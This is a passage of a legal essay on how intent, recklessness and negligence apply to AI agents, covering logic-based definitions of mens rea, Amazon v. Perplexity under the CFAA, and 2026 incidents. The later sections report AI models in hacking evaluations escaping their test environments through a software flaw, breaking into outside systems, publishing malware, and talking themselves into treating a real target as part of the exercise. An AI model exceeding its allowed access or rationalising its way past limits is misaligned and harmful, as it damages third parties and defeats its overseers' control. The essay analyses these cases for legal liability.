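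*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the opposite problem, that obeying laws made for people may not be enough, because some acts that are harmless when a person does them are harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems. It also expresses doubt that concepts such as intent carry over to AI straightforwardly. At the workshop, participants split evenly on whether a person's mental state is an inner fact or whatever best explains and predicts their behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the second view, which lets a court attribute an intention without deciding whether the system has experiences. Many nonetheless remained sceptical about attributing mental states to AI at all.

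### Making mental elements checkable

A precise definition of "knowingly" helps a court or a tester decide whether an agent acted knowingly. Broersen (2009) gives one in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'* by combining stit logic, the logic behind Horty's betting puzzles, with operators for knowledge and obligation. He treats each mode of mens rea as the condition for violating a different type of obligation.

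To apply a simplified form of the idea to the car, let [car]v mean "the car sees to it that it enters a cyclist's path". K again stands for knowledge, in this case the car's.

| What the rule forbids | When the car violates it |
|---|---|
| Entering a cyclist's path at all (strict liability) | [car]v |
| Doing so knowingly | K[car]v |
| Doing so when it can't rule this out | [car]v ∧ ¬K¬[car]v |

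The last condition is the same as strict liability, although it looks like a first approximation to recklessness. Broersen uses the standard logic of knowledge, S5, in which whatever an agent knows is true. If the car is in fact entering a cyclist's path, it can't know that it isn't, so ¬K¬[car]v follows. S5 also implies that when the car doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. A car that is sincerely certain the lane is clear therefore gets the same verdict as a car that saw a shadow and took a chance.

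Belief can distinguish these cars because beliefs can be false. The certain car believes that it is not entering a cyclist's path, B¬[car]v, while the car that took a chance can't rule it out, M[car]v. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen later extended this kind of logic from knowledge to belief. But M is too broad to define recklessness because it covers any possibility, and recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, so the definition also needs a probability.

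Negligence is harder, since it depends on what the car should have believed. No formula about the car's actual beliefs can express that, so the tester has to add a standard for what the sensor data supported. Acting on purpose requires an intention, and Ramírez Abarca (2023) adds intentions to the logic in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*. He builds on Broersen's division of responsibility into causal, informational and motivational kinds, which roughly concern what an agent brought about, knew and aimed at.

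With definitions like these, a program can check whether a described case meets the condition for a given level of fault, but someone still has to establish from logs and tests what the agent knew or believed.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US statute on breaking into computers. One of its provisions applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. If an AI agent accesses the computer, a court has to decide who counts as "whoever".

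A federal appeals court first considered this question in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can search for goods and order them on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, and sued in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*, a district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred the assistant from the site. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a website can shut out a third party even if users have shared their passwords with that party.

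On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated that order. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The user's browser communicates with Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

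The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, and the case went back to the district court. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) quotes the judges as declining to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now sue instead.

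The decision does not refute the law-following proposal. The judges were interpreting the word "whoever" in an existing statute, while O'Keefe and colleagues want new statutes that cover AI agents.

### Whose intent counts in the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to Mondaq (2026), the test environment's only link to the internet ran through third-party software. The models found a flaw in that software on 9 July, reached the internet, and two days later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models.

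The Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects these companies less than it protected Perplexity, because they started the runs themselves and there was no separate user to whom a court could attribute the access. National Law Review suggests that a provider may be more exposed if its own infrastructure contacts the other party's servers, or if the agent acts without a specific instruction from a user or bypasses technical barriers. Much of this fits the intrusions, but Anthropic's tests ran in an environment belonging to its contractor, Irregular, so it is less clear who accessed the servers.

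Even if a company accessed the systems, the prosecution still has to prove intent.

| CFAA offence | Required state of mind | Difficulty in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information by unauthorised access | Intentional access | No employee is known to have chosen to enter the outside systems |
| Damaging a computer by sending code | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | No employee is known to have intended damage to outsiders |
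| Damaging a computer through unauthorised access | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage | Recklessness about the access itself is not enough |

Mondaq argues that a company could be reckless under the last offence if it runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. But in the text Mondaq quotes, recklessness applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A company that carelessly lets its models escape doesn't obviously meet that requirement.

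The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them. He hadn't meant to do damage, but the court held that intending the unauthorised access was enough. He wrote the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic intended their models to attack only test targets. That difference probably best explains why prosecutors charged Morris and not the companies. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that CFAA violations are unlikely here because no human decided to break in, and argues that the lack of real damage also helps the companies.

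The result would be different if a court could attribute a model's state of mind to the company, as courts often do with an employee's. Anthropic's research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, so there is little sign that it knowingly attacked an outsider. Mythos 5 considered that its plan might be a real attack and then convinced itself otherwise, which looks more like recklessness. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that 15 real systems then downloaded and ran the malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published.

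Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, and in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. This resembles Liparota's case. The court in *Morris* assumed that the word "intentionally" in an earlier version of the statute covered the lack of authorisation as well as the access. If the same is true of the current version, a sincere belief that the owner had agreed would be a defence, even if the belief was unreasonable. A jury might well doubt that the belief was sincere, since the model adopted it just when it needed a reason to continue.

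Mondaq observed in August 2026 that no court had yet ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it can't remove the CFAA's intent requirement.

Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into an Australian government website on 18 June after meeting obstacles. Australia's government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it, and a parliamentary inquiry is under way. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer interviewed for the article, doubts that a company can avoid responsibility simply by saying the AI acted on its own.

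### What negligence would require of the developer

An organisation whose systems an agent has broken into can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended the break-in. It would have to sue under state tort law, because the CFAA allows some civil claims but excludes those for negligent design of software. It would need to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Proving that kind of loss can be difficult, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

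A common test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose it costs $2,000 to check that a test environment has no internet connection, and that a connected environment would lead to break-ins costing outsiders $150,000. Under this test, skipping the check is negligent if the probability of an unnoticed connection is above 1 in 75. That probability is the one a careful developer would have estimated beforehand, without knowing the outcome.

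Jurors may not reason this way. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report describes research that found jurors give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. A claimant against Anthropic could point to the company's own practice. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the evaluations ran without the monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful activity) that Anthropic uses on its public models, and that by Anthropic's account these would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic could answer that a test of hacking ability can't run with the hacking blocked. That is a fair reason to turn off the classifiers, but it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring.

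The two companies also made different mistakes. Anthropic believed its tests had no connection to the internet, so the question is whether it should have checked. OpenAI knew about the link in its test environment and relied on third-party software to guard it. A claimant would ask whether a flaw in that software was foreseeable, given that the models under test were built to find flaws. After the July disclosures, any developer would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

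Mondaq advises companies to keep a record whenever they decide to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved the decision. Such a record can show that the company took care, but it can also be evidence of recklessness if it shows that the company knew about a risk and accepted it. The record therefore protects only companies that acted on what they wrote down.

An alternative is to judge the agent's conduct as well as the developer's. One proposal in the workshop report treats an AI agent as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined average for humans and AIs doing the same thing. That test could work for cars around school buses if companies published how often their cars encounter a school bus. It is hard to apply to the security tests because nobody knows how often human testers attack the wrong company. Another proposal lowers the developer's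 standard of care when the AI behaved more reasonably. Anthropic would then face a lower standard for the research model, which stopped, than for Opus 4.7, which did not.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, applies only if the employee committed a tort. If an AI agent is a tool and can't commit one, the doctrine doesn't make the company liable. A legislature can avoid this problem by naming the responsible party. Texas did this for driverless cars in 2017, when it made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law. Texas courts can therefore decide who is responsible for an illegal pass without determining what the car believed.
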